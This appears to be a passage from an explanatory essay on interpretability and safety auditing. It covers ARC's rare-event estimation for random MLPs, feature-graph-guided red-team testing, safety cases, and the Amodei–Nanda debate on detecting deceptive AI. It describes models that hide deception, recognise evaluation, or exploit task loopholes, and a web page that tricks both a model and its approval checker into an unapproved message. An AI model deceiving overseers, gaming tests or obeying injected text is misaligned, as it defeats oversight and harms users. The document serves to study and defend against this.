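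Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated average outputs from the weights for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Suppose a neuron receives two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, through weights of 3 and 4. Its pre-activation has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output of its ReLU is 5/√(2π) ≈ 2.0. The chance that its pre-activation exceeds 30, six standard deviations, is about one in a billion. Both numbers can be calculated from the weights and the input distribution without running the neuron.

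With many layers, the neurons' values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method carries forward their means, their covariances and a limited number of corrections from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it matched the accuracy of sampling with as little as a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Its advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper.

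The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular combinations of neurons matter much more than they would by chance, and the method doesn't track these combinations. ARC suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which combinations to track and updating that advice after each training step. Following the network through training may be necessary because, as ARC notes, most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

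Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that good explanations of networks' behaviour very likely exist, but that it is less than 50% likely that finding them is about as tractable as training the networks. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network itself. ARC therefore isn't trying to build a feature graph with labels such as "concealment", although its approach also starts from the weights.

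### What an estimate gives up

An estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it. ARC gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, and multiplying them as if the conditions were independent gives 10⁻¹⁸. But if one odd phrase causes all three conditions, and nothing else causes any of them, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

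Even a correct estimate applies only to one distribution of inputs and, like a clean test record, doesn't cover an attacker who knows a text that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failures on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. For inputs of 100 tokens, the distribution could make every text equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such texts, so the auditor would have to show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ to rule out even one bad text. The experiments on language models estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

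### Claims with conditions

An auditor can instead keep a guarantee but limit the inputs it covers. For a domain as small as two-digit addition, running every prompt is easier than analyzing the weights. Weight analysis is more useful when the guarantee depends on conditions a program can check while the model runs.

Suppose C's activation is at most 12 and the denominator that normalises the stream before S reads it is at least 0.8. C's direct contribution to S is then at most 12 × 0.02/0.8 = 0.3. The deployed system can check both conditions at every token and stop any request that violates either, so the limit holds for every request that gets through, including an attacker's. The limit covers only C's direct contribution. To measure C's whole effect for a given prompt, the system could run the model again with C's contribution removed, which needs no feature graph but roughly doubles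 the compute.

A claim can also be limited to the replacement model. In a sparsely connected transcoder, an auditor might establish that every path from C to S passes through one feature, G. That doesn't prove anything about the original model, but the auditor can test the claim there by holding G's contribution fixed and removing C's. If S still changes, the original has a path from C to S that the replacement lacks.

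### Using the graph to choose tests

False connections matter less when researchers use the graph only to choose what to test, because following one up wastes a few prompts but doesn't invalidate a guarantee. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes "harmful requests" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that get input from features for many specific kinds of harm. These features are a natural starting point for such tests.

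A tester could compare those inputs with the categories in an ordinary set of refusal tests and write new prompts for any kind of harm that the set leaves out. It may be more serious if the developer forbids some kind of request but no feature for it connects strongly to the "harmful requests" features, because the model might not detect that such requests are harmful. Features with strong negative weights are also worth testing, because they may point to wording that hides the harm in a request.

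For S, the tester would look for features that have a large virtual weight to S but rarely or never fire with it in the data. ERA and TWERA filter out these connections. The baking feature from the earlier example is one such feature. If it fired at 1, it would add 5 to S, more than enough to overcome the bias. A tester would try conversations about baking in which the model is able to send messages. Most tests like this will find no problem, but a test set built from common uses would probably never include them.

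The auditor should decide in advance which leads to follow, how many prompts to write for each, and what counts as a success, such as a message sent without the user's approval. If the prompts activate the relevant features but none produces a success, the search has failed. If no prompt activates the baking feature, that lead is still untested. If the feature activates and S doesn't rise, either something else is suppressing S or the graph is wrong about the original model.

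A failed search for a flaw is stronger evidence that the flaw is absent when the same search more often finds flaws that do exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a way to check this in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

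Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of flaw. If the search method finds four out of five planted flaws of that kind, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the method finds only one in five, the chance is still about 8%. Flaws that arise in training may be harder to find than planted ones. To justify using the graph, the auditor would need to show that testers with the graph find more flaws than testers who spend the same time without it.

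### What a safety case can use

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe to deploy. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an assistant that can send messages, the main claim might be that no message goes out without the user's approval. The developer could support it with ordinary tests, a search guided by the feature graph, and a separate program that checks for approval before each message goes out.

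The failure rates of these safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If the model attempts an unapproved message on one request in 10,000, and the checking program misses one test case in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one unapproved message per ten million requests. But a web page that tricks the model into believing that the user has approved might trick the checking program too. If every real attempt comes from a page that tricks both, the rate is one in 10,000.

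A feature graph can provide stronger evidence against deployment than for it. A single route from concealment to sending, confirmed by experiments on the original model, would be a good reason to delay deployment. Finding no such route in the graph is much weaker evidence for deploying the model.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Amodei argues that observing behaviour alone can't do this because a deceptive model would try to look honest. Looking inside a model might also let developers block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

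Amodei based this optimism on recent progress in finding features and tracing circuits, and on the experiment with planted flaws. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, and acknowledged that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, far more than researchers had found.

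Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper that introduced the transcoder equations used here, is less hopeful about reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to check the results against, and it is hard to show that deception is absent. Nanda thinks some people trust interpretability too much because they hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard. An intelligent enough system could defeat those tests, but that doesn't make interpretability reliable. Nanda recommends using both as parts of a wider set of defences.

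Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than they sound, because a scan that finds most problems could be very useful and still be less reliable than Nanda has in mind. Amodei doesn't promise a guarantee for every input, and Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that neither interpretability nor anything else is likely to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. The evidence favours Nanda on whether a missing pathway in a feature graph shows that a model is safe, because the transcoder's errors alone can be larger than the effect an auditor is trying to rule out.

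Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that even if developers detect misalignment, they may not have a good way to fix it, and further training could teach the model to hide the problem better. For this reason, ARC wants explanations good enough to train against.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks with today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, where simple activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal state, worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can weaken a model's signal that it is in a test and check whether its good behaviour depends on that signal. They learn this only for the prompts they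 try, but they don't need a complete list of features or a faithful replacement for the model.
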